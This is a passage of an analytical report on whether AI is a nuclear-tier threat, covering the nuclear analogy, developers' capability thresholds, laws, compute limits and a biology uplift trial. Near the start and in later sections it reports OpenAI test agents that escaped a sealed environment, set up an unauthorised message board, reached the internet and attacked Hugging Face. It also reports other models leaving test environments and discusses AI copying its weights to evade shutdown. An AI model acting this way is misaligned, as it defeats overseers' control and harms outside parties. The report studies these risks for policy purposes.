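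Her main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) in a supposedly sealed environment. The agents set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They then found a weakness that let them reach the internet, and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task. The incident is good evidence that agents can escape a sealed environment and attack an outsider without being told to. It is much weaker evidence that they could cause a catastrophe, since they were pursuing a narrow goal and killed nobody.

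We have no past cases from which to estimate how many people would die if control of an AI system were permanently lost, and informed guesses range from zero to human extinction. A runaway system would need some means of killing people, such as a pathogen or an attack on essential services, so the worst outcomes also require the abilities in the two neighbouring columns of the table. Loss of control removes the need for a human attacker, which is a substantial change because most people who know how to cause a catastrophe do not want to, and we cannot assume the same restraint in a machine.

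Whether switching an AI system off is an effective defence depends mostly on where it is running. An operator can cut the power to its own data centre, but if the system has copied its weights to other people's machines, someone has to find the copies first. A frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware, which limits where copies can run, but the system could rent that hardware under a false name or hack into it.

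### The case for resemblance

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists ten features that AI and nuclear weapons share, including catastrophic risk, dual use, military applications and the danger of miscalculation. Klyman and Piliero conclude that the differences matter more, so they had little reason to exaggerate the similarities. The table supports their claim about catastrophic risk for biological weapons and, with much less certainty, for loss of control.

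AI's military resemblance to nuclear weapons lies partly in what it could do to them. Nuclear deterrence works if each side's weapons can survive a first strike, because an attacker can then expect to be destroyed in return. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board, would break deterrence between the United States and China. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) addresses the same fear, that a power with a large enough lead in AI might be able to cripple its rival's nuclear forces before they could respond. AI would then rival nuclear weapons in strategic importance by making them less reliable, but this shift in the balance of power would not give AI any destructive force of its own.

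Both AI and nuclear weapons have drawn great powers into competition, though experts describe that competition in different terms. Klyman and Piliero write that both technologies led to arms races. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is not a specific weapon system, but see a possible arms race in its military uses. Whatever the competition is called, a government that fears falling behind may accept risks that it would otherwise refuse. Hatz cites a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. In the model, the danger is especially high when rivals are closely matched.

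AI and nuclear technology are also both dual-use, though Klyman and Piliero think the line between peaceful and military work is much sharper for nuclear technology. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, whereas an AI system that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They overstate how sharp the nuclear line is. France separates plutonium from used fuel for civil purposes, and a centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. But inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, and there is no comparable way to measure whether someone is asking a question for medical purposes or in order to kill.

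For people who want controls, the most important resemblance is probably that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model requires advanced chips. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the computing power needed to build AI models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

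Horowitz and Kahn describe this supply chain but deny that chips are comparable to uranium. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and they expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually because those companies have strong economic reasons to do so. Better algorithms can also raise a model's performance without better chips.

Chips may well be scarce enough to determine who can train a frontier model this year. Limiting plutonium limits the number of bombs, because the plutonium in one bomb cannot also be used in another. But the same chips can train one model after another, and anyone who has a finished model can copy it for almost nothing. Limiting chips therefore restricts the number of developers and the number of copies people can run at once, but does much less to restrict who has a copy.

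Gibbons also sees a resemblance in how much power one person can hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly personal decision to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She finds the comparison useful but thinks the president faces stronger checks. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer to investors and shareholders. This is a good argument for outside checks on the release of dangerous models, but it isn't evidence that the models are dangerous, because that is one of its premises.

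### The case against

The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *AI Am Become Death*, thinks the comparison fails immediately because a bomb exists to destroy things, whereas even people who expect AI to end in disaster accept that it has good uses. It would be fairer to compare AI with nuclear technology as a whole, which also produces electricity. Even then, Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every part of the economy. Society would therefore lose far more benefits from strict controls on AI than from strict controls on uranium. AI's wider usefulness is a strong reason to choose the controls carefully, but it does not reduce the number of deaths that a model could help to cause.

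Some defenders of the comparison give a better answer by comparing AI with nuclear material instead of a bomb. In a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval translated into Russian, two experts report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described the most powerful models as nuclear material that could be made into weapons. Uranium has peaceful uses too, and it needs a lot of further work before it can destroy a city. But Amodei has also likened selling Nvidia chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Siegler objects that this treats the chips as the bomb, when AI is what the chips produce.

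Ownership is another clear difference. Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Private companies have also done much of the work on American nuclear weapons, starting with DuPont, which built the plutonium reactors at Hanford during the Second World War, but the government ordered that work and owned the results. An AI company chooses what to build and whom to sell it to, and it has strong commercial reasons to sell widely.

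Models are also easier to move and hide than nuclear equipment. Other countries are quite likely to notice a shipment of reactors, centrifuges or fuel, whereas a model is a set of files. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, stresses that people can copy, transfer and adapt a model. Hatz reports that researchers who favour controls on chips have a similar concern, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect than uranium, and because the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

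These differences mostly cast doubt on whether nuclear-style controls would work. They do little to show that AI is less dangerous, and it may be more dangerous because it is easy to copy. A critic who denies the danger needs other arguments, and the best candidates concern how AI causes harm and the value of having it.

According to Gibbons, a nuclear weapon harms people directly, while a released model causes harm indirectly, when people use it maliciously. This is a strong point about biological weapons, because the attacker could fail or be stopped by the police at each additional step. It is weaker for AI that acts by itself. Gibbons's own example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face, does not fit her description very well because they had no malicious user. As companies give agents longer tasks and more access, fewer of the steps between a model and the harm will require a person.

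Horowitz and Kahn argue that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, because a state either has them or does not. Even a crude old bomb transforms a country's position, which helps explain why Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so a second-rate model has no such effect. They accept that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

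For states using ordinary AI, strategic value probably depends on how their models compare with rivals' models, not on reaching a fixed threshold. But a small group that wants a pathogen does not need the best model, only one that is good enough. A model that reached that level would remain usable after better ones appeared, much as an old warhead still works. Klyman and Piliero noted that many models just one generation behind the frontier were free to download. Misuse can therefore have a threshold, although better defences could raise it.

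### Industrialisation as a rival comparison

Many of these objections suggest that AI has more in common with industrialisation than with nuclear weapons. Steam power and electricity also spread through the whole economy, mostly through private companies, and the same factories could make farm machinery or guns. Industrialisation made war far deadlier, but instead of treating industry as a weapon, governments wrote separate rules for boilers, explosives and working conditions, and later banned particular products such as poison gas. This comparison favours regulating particular uses of AI over controlling the technology itself.

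Chakravorti (2026) argued in *Foreign Policy* that people compare AI to the Industrial Revolution and electrification by reflex, and that nuclear weapons are a better comparison. He cited AI's systemic risks, its need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. The last two don't favour the nuclear comparison, because industrialisation had them too. Investors speculated wildly on railways, and factory law lagged decades behind the factories.

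A better reason to doubt the industrial comparison is that industrialisation took generations, and no factory owner could kill a million people with one decision. If an AI model gave a small group that power, industrialisation would be the wrong comparison for that model, even if it were right for nearly every other use of AI. The nuclear and industrial comparisons can both hold if neither has to cover all of AI.

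### The missing Hiroshima and the nuclear record

In the essay that Minval translated, the two experts stress that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that models left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The experts doubt that these incidents will produce lasting political pressure for oversight, because their meaning is unclear, they are remote from most people's lives, and they have not caused large-scale harm. This is persuasive as political analysis, but the absence of a comparable event does not measure how dangerous AI is, since the atomic bomb was just as destructive before it was used on Hiroshima.

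The same experts think the comparison overstates how well nuclear policy has worked. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would have nuclear weapons within a decade, and today only nine do. Treaties and inspectors are part of the reason, but American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up largely because of the cost. Israeli air strikes ended the programmes in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to have the bomb and got it. The absence of nuclear war is also partly due to luck, since a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American forces during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

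People who call AI nuclear-tier because nuclear controls have worked so well somewhat overstate the success of those controls. The controls also applied to material that was relatively easy to count and to weapons that governments owned.

### Learning from the differences

Hatz defends the comparison without denying any of this. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that combined AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then checked the reference lists of the studies she selected. She included studies that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded work that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, and work that made no clear recommendations. This left 43 studies.

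The method suits a review meant to collect lessons, but it can't show what share of experts think AI resembles nuclear weapons. Researchers who found the comparison useless would have had little reason to write a study that qualified for the review.

She sorted the studies into four problem areas. Work on the early development of transformative technologies includes a study of the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep research on nuclear fission secret. Work on international security includes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal in which states would refrain from seeking sole control of superintelligence because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure. Work on international institutions uses the International Atomic Energy Agency and arms treaties as models. Work on domestic safety regulation draws on the rules for nuclear power stations, aviation, medicines and finance. Even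 these studies make several different nuclear comparisons, since a researcher can draw on reactor safety without believing that AI is like a bomb.

Hatz's central finding is that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful even if the two are not closely similar. The comparison gives researchers well-developed concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave, and it also provides warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One study concludes that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Citing Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the philosopher Toby Ord warns AI developers not to put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time to do it later. Hatz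 thinks it is useful even to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

This is a convincing case for studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support classifying AI as a nuclear-tier threat. If a lesson holds despite large differences between two technologies, it can't be evidence that they are equally dangerous. Ord's warning about spies would be just as sensible for a company guarding a new battery design. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, conclude from the nuclear experience that governing AI domestically is more urgent than building international frameworks, but someone could accept that advice while believing that AI is no more dangerous than aviation.

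The remaining use Hatz identifies for nuclear history is to widen the range of policies people will consider. This is where studying that history can most easily turn into classifying AI as a nuclear-tier threat. She argues that an international monopoly over computing power is easier to discuss because governments once seriously discussed handing nuclear technology to an international body. But those governments had just seen two cities destroyed. The precedent justifies discussing such a monopoly. Before adopting one, a government would need evidence that the danger from AI is great enough to outweigh the drawbacks, which the events of the 1940s can't provide.

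## Where have AI developers and lawmakers drawn the line for catastrophic risk?

AI companies and lawmakers have set very different thresholds for catastrophic harm. California's law starts at 51 people killed or seriously injured. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, which killed at least seven million people. A model can cross one of these thresholds without coming near the destructive power of a nuclear weapon, because nobody set them to decide whether AI is a nuclear-tier threat.

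### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold combines a dangerous ability, a test for it, and a response the developer has promised in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches the High level for biological and chemical weapons if it can give a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" means that the company compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the previous one instead, the added help might look small at every release even as the total grew large.

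OpenAI tests for this ability by asking a model about five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It uses a version of the model that rarely refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI decides in advance which scores on the automated tests would suggest that the model may have crossed the threshold. Experts can then investigate further, sometimes with laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

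No single score determines a model's classification, and doubt can be enough to trigger the stronger protections. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law. A "High" label may therefore mean that OpenAI demonstrated the capability, or only that it could not rule it out.

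OpenAI has promised not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

### The companies' current thresholds

The table paraphrases the thresholds closest to the nuclear comparison. A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

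| Threshold | Ability | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | No further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
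| OpenAI, High, cyber | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable flaws | As for High biological, plus protection against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Develops zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | No further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
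| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Filters, controlled access, attempts to break its own safeguards, and security against theft |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replaces the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to new weapons with catastrophic potential | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |

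OpenAI's two levels differ mainly in whether the pathway to harm is new. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could introduce unprecedented pathways. At both levels, "severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. But OpenAI expects the worst Critical cases to do more harm, and warns that a new pathogen as dangerous as those on the American government's highest-priority list could cause millions of deaths.

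OpenAI also has thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, because progress could become too fast for the company to keep control. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical level would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

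OpenAI has no High or Critical level for nuclear weapons. In 2025 it moved them to a list of research subjects. It argued that building a bomb takes classified expertise, specialised equipment and fissile material, and that nobody can fully study the threat outside a classified setting. The company is much more worried that AI will help someone make a pathogen.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly separates known weapons from new ones. Its CB-2 threshold is based on a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. To make a new weapon, that team would ordinarily have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of the specialist, from designing the agent to dispersing it. According to a footnote, Anthropic has in mind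 weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

Anthropic revised the CB-2 definition on 26 May 2026, saying the new wording would better match the threat it had in mind. The policy described here is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift, in reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Because expected harm takes probability into account, the level depends on how many people would attempt an attack as well as on what the model can do.

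Many risk specialists would prefer thresholds based on expected harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, recommended estimating the likelihood and severity of each harm where possible, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. In its example, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5 per cent chance is not. Companies have mostly tested models' abilities instead, because such tests are easier to run and do not require uncertain estimates of what people will do with a model. However, these tests do not measure how likely a catastrophe is.

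### Changes since August 2026

OpenAI has kept its High and Critical definitions but changed much of what surrounds them. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, after finding preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cyberattacks, it still described that update as future work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restated the Critical cyber threshold in almost the same words as in 2025.

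According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November that the company was still using its old labels for new models.

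### The definitions in law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

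New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 aligned it with California's definition.

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and can include damage that kills nobody. OpenAI's compliance document, for instance, covers the manipulation of elections and public opinion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

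Companies have responded to these definitions by keeping their own and addressing the legal ones in separate documents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and covers SB 53 separately. OpenAI's own framework sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of people harmed, while its compliance document uses a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

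The law's lower figure has had little effect on OpenAI's thresholds. In the compliance document, the top two tiers for weapons and cyberattacks closely follow the wording for High and Critical in the company's own framework. A model that could help someone kill 60 people does not reach a stricter tier just because the law counts 60 deaths as catastrophic. In practice, the company still decides which abilities are dangerous enough to require more protection.

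### What compute thresholds measure and miss

Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models a law covers. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a model that used less. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold.

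A language model's training compute is fairly easy to estimate. It is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four to correct the model's errors.

Meta's Llama 3.1, published in 2024, had 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European line and below California's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released five months later, used only 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a tenth as much and below both lines. In DeepSeek's own tests, it still scored higher than Llama 3.1 on most measures.

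Training compute is an imperfect guide to a model's ability, because developers can learn to get more ability from the same compute. They can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, or let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much training as before. Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, used about 10^24 FLOP, and any dangers it poses have little to do with its size relative to a chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, addressed this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

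Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which developers to examine. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Training on this scale is also expensive, so most small companies stay below the thresholds. Crossing 10^25 FLOP is a reason to test a model but does not show that it is dangerous. As computing gets cheaper, more models will cross that threshold, including weaker ones.

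### How far these lines are from a nuclear weapon

The table shows the Office of Technology Assessment's estimates of deaths from one nuclear weapon, which range from 23,000 to 1.9 million, divided by the minimum harm in each definition. For these calculations, OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000, and the COVID-19 death toll is seven million.

| Definition | Minimum harm | Hiroshima-sized bomb | Hydrogen bomb |
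|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | 460 to 1,600 times the minimum | 11,400 to 38,000 times |
| European Union | No figure | No comparison possible | No comparison possible |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | 12 to 40 times | 285 to 950 times |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Comparable to COVID-19 | About 1/300 to 1/90 | About 1/12 to 1/4 |

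The thresholds in the two state laws are about 500 to 40,000 times lower than the death toll from a single nuclear weapon, and the real gap is larger because the laws count serious injuries as well as deaths. OpenAI's threshold is 10 to 1,000 times lower. Anthropic's CB-2 is the only threshold in the table that exceeds that death toll.

The state laws were written to cover events closer in scale to a major terrorist attack or industrial disaster. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and severely injuring about 50. If a frontier model had given the cult expert help, that attack would have passed California's casualty threshold. An AI that launched a worm like NotPetya without supervision might pass the $1 billion threshold without killing anyone, though lawyers could dispute how much of the loss counted as property loss.

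A low threshold is reasonable for these laws because they mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which makes sense well before a danger reaches nuclear size. The definitions also have no upper limit, so they cover an engineered pandemic as well as a subway attack. A model that poses a "catastrophic risk" under Californian law is therefore not necessarily a nuclear-tier threat. Reaching CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical biological level would be much better evidence of one, since both concern weapons that could kill millions. But these levels describe the harm a completed weapon could do, not how likely someone is to complete one.

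### The charge that developers set their own standard

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies choose how much risk everyone else must bear. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should only measure a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. AI companies both estimate the danger of their own products and decide whether it is acceptable.

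For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of a one in 10,000 yearly risk of death per person, about the same as the routine risks people already accept, and a design target of one in 100 million. Suppose an AI model created a yearly chance of an attack that would kill 1.9 million people, the top estimate for a hydrogen bomb, in a country of 340 million. To meet Starr's design target, that chance would have to be below about one in 560,000. None of the company thresholds described above gives a maximum probability, so nobody can check whether they are stricter or weaker than Starr's limits.

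The same arithmetic shows a problem with using the nuclear numbers directly. A 1 per cent yearly chance of the attack would give each person an average risk of about one in 18,000, which is within Starr's upper bound. But few governments would tolerate a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing a city. Rare disasters therefore need a limit on the chance of any event that kills a great many people at once, as well as a limit on each person's risk. Khlaaf and Myers West describe both kinds of limit and note that democracies have historically used a mixture.

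Their argument is mostly about military systems failing, whereas the company thresholds are mostly about people misusing a model that works. Engineers can use records of other valves to estimate how often a valve will stick, but there is no similar record of terrorists using chatbots. This makes Starr's numbers harder to apply, but the complaint about who decides still stands. Caputo and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to the companies' methods, also called the choice of risk level an important political question that governments had left to the developers. SB 53 has only partly changed this, because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks but lets them set their own thresholds.

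Khlaaf and Myers West do not believe that AI is a nuclear-tier threat. They regard the existential risks as speculative and point out that AI is not itself a weapon. They object that people who compare AI to nuclear technology have abandoned the safety methods that nuclear engineers developed. This is a fair challenge, because if the danger is that great, the case for an externally set limit on the risk is stronger.

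### Scoring the frameworks

SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, compared those companies' promises with practice in older industries. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from aviation, finance and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

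The assessors acknowledge that the low scores reflect a young field as well as weak promises. But a company that matched the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 51 per cent. Inexperience can't explain the gap between 18 and 51 per cent, because at least one competitor had already made each of the missing commitments. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive in charge of risk.

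All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. They tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions, which separately supports Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint. Outsiders cannot tell when a company has relaxed a limit it never stated.

The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a careless company that promised a lot could outscore a careful one with a vague document. The assessors recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after it was scored, so its score does not apply to the current version.

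### The developers' reply

Developers answer that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules, and that rules written too early would direct effort at the wrong dangers. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be sufficient. Its policy therefore recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold instead of following a fixed list of measures. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument.

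OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives this reply some support. Before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company had mainly monitored internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest. It later acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The attack came from an internal test rather than a customer's use of a released model, so a detailed law written in 2024 might well have missed it by concentrating on released products. But OpenAI's flexible, voluntary rules missed it too, so the incident shows that the danger was hard to foresee, not that developers are better placed than lawmakers to foresee it.

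Flexibility has also let companies weaken their promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It no longer commits to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other companies do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

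These are understandable responses to competition, but Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival would slow that decline but not prevent it, because the minimum it sets drops whenever the least protective company weakens its safeguards.

The reply is persuasive about tests but much less persuasive about the limit itself. A government could set a maximum acceptable probability of an attack that kills, say, 10,000 people, and let developers change their tests and safeguards as they learn more. That probability would be hard to estimate, and the first estimates would probably be poor, but the limit would not change each time a competitor cut back on safety. Anthropic goes part of the way towards this in its policy, where it says that the best arrangement would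 probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

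## Have current AI systems reached nuclear-scale danger?

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both placed models above thresholds for dangerous ability, but nobody had publicly shown that an AI model could cause deaths on the scale of a nuclear weapon. No AI-assisted attack was publicly known to have killed large numbers of people. The evidence for both statements is patchy. Most tests cover only part of an attack, and the largest experiment on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work used models from mid-2025.

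The table gives the companies' main findings for models from the second half of 2026.

| Model | Month | Company's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | CB-1 for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | CB-1, but not CB-2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Critical for cyberattacks |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Still below CB-2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | November | Critical for cyberattacks, High for biological and chemical weapons |

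CB-1 covers helping people with basic training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare experts needed to make new ones. Anthropic also releases each Mythos model under the name Fable. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is the same model with strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, so anyone can use it, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

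### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with practical biology. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

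The researchers had decided in advance to judge the models mainly by how many people finished all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

Nine successes are far too few to show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish. They later calculated that, because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

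Other measures were more favourable to the models. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

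### How small gains multiply

A small gain on one task can matter a great deal if an attack takes several steps and AI gives a similar gain on each. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes five independent steps and a novice has a 30 per cent chance of completing each. The novice's chance of completing all five is 0.24 per cent, or about one in 410. If AI makes each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance per step rises to 42 per cent and the chance of completing all five rises to 1.3 per cent, or about one in 77.

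The table repeats the calculation with both ends of the trial's interval.

| Effect of AI on each step | Success per step | Success on all five | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30% | 0.24% | 1 |
| 0.74 times as likely (low end) | 22.2% | 0.05% | 0.22 times |
| 1.4 times as likely (estimate) | 42% | 1.3% | 5.4 times |
| 2.62 times as likely (high end) | 78.6% | 30% | 123 times |

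At the low end, a novice who trusted the AI would be less than a quarter as likely to succeed as one who ignored it. At the high end, nearly a third of novices would complete the whole attack. We can't tell from the trial which is closer to the truth, so it is weak evidence for claims that AI is harmless in biology or that it already enables beginners to make such weapons.

The calculation exaggerates the range somewhat because it assumes that AI has the same extreme effect on every step. The effects on real steps may also not simply multiply. In the trial's statistical model, AI made success on all three central tasks together an estimated 1.32 times as likely. If the tasks were independent and AI made success on each 1.42 times as likely, the combined figure would be about 2.9. One likely reason for the gap is that people who are good at one laboratory task tend to be good at others, so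 the tasks are not independent.

Hong and colleagues also gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both. If an attacker had a one in 100 chance of doing so, with or without AI, every figure in the third column would be 100 times smaller, and the estimate with AI would fall from one in 77 to about one in 7,700.

### Newer models and more skilled users

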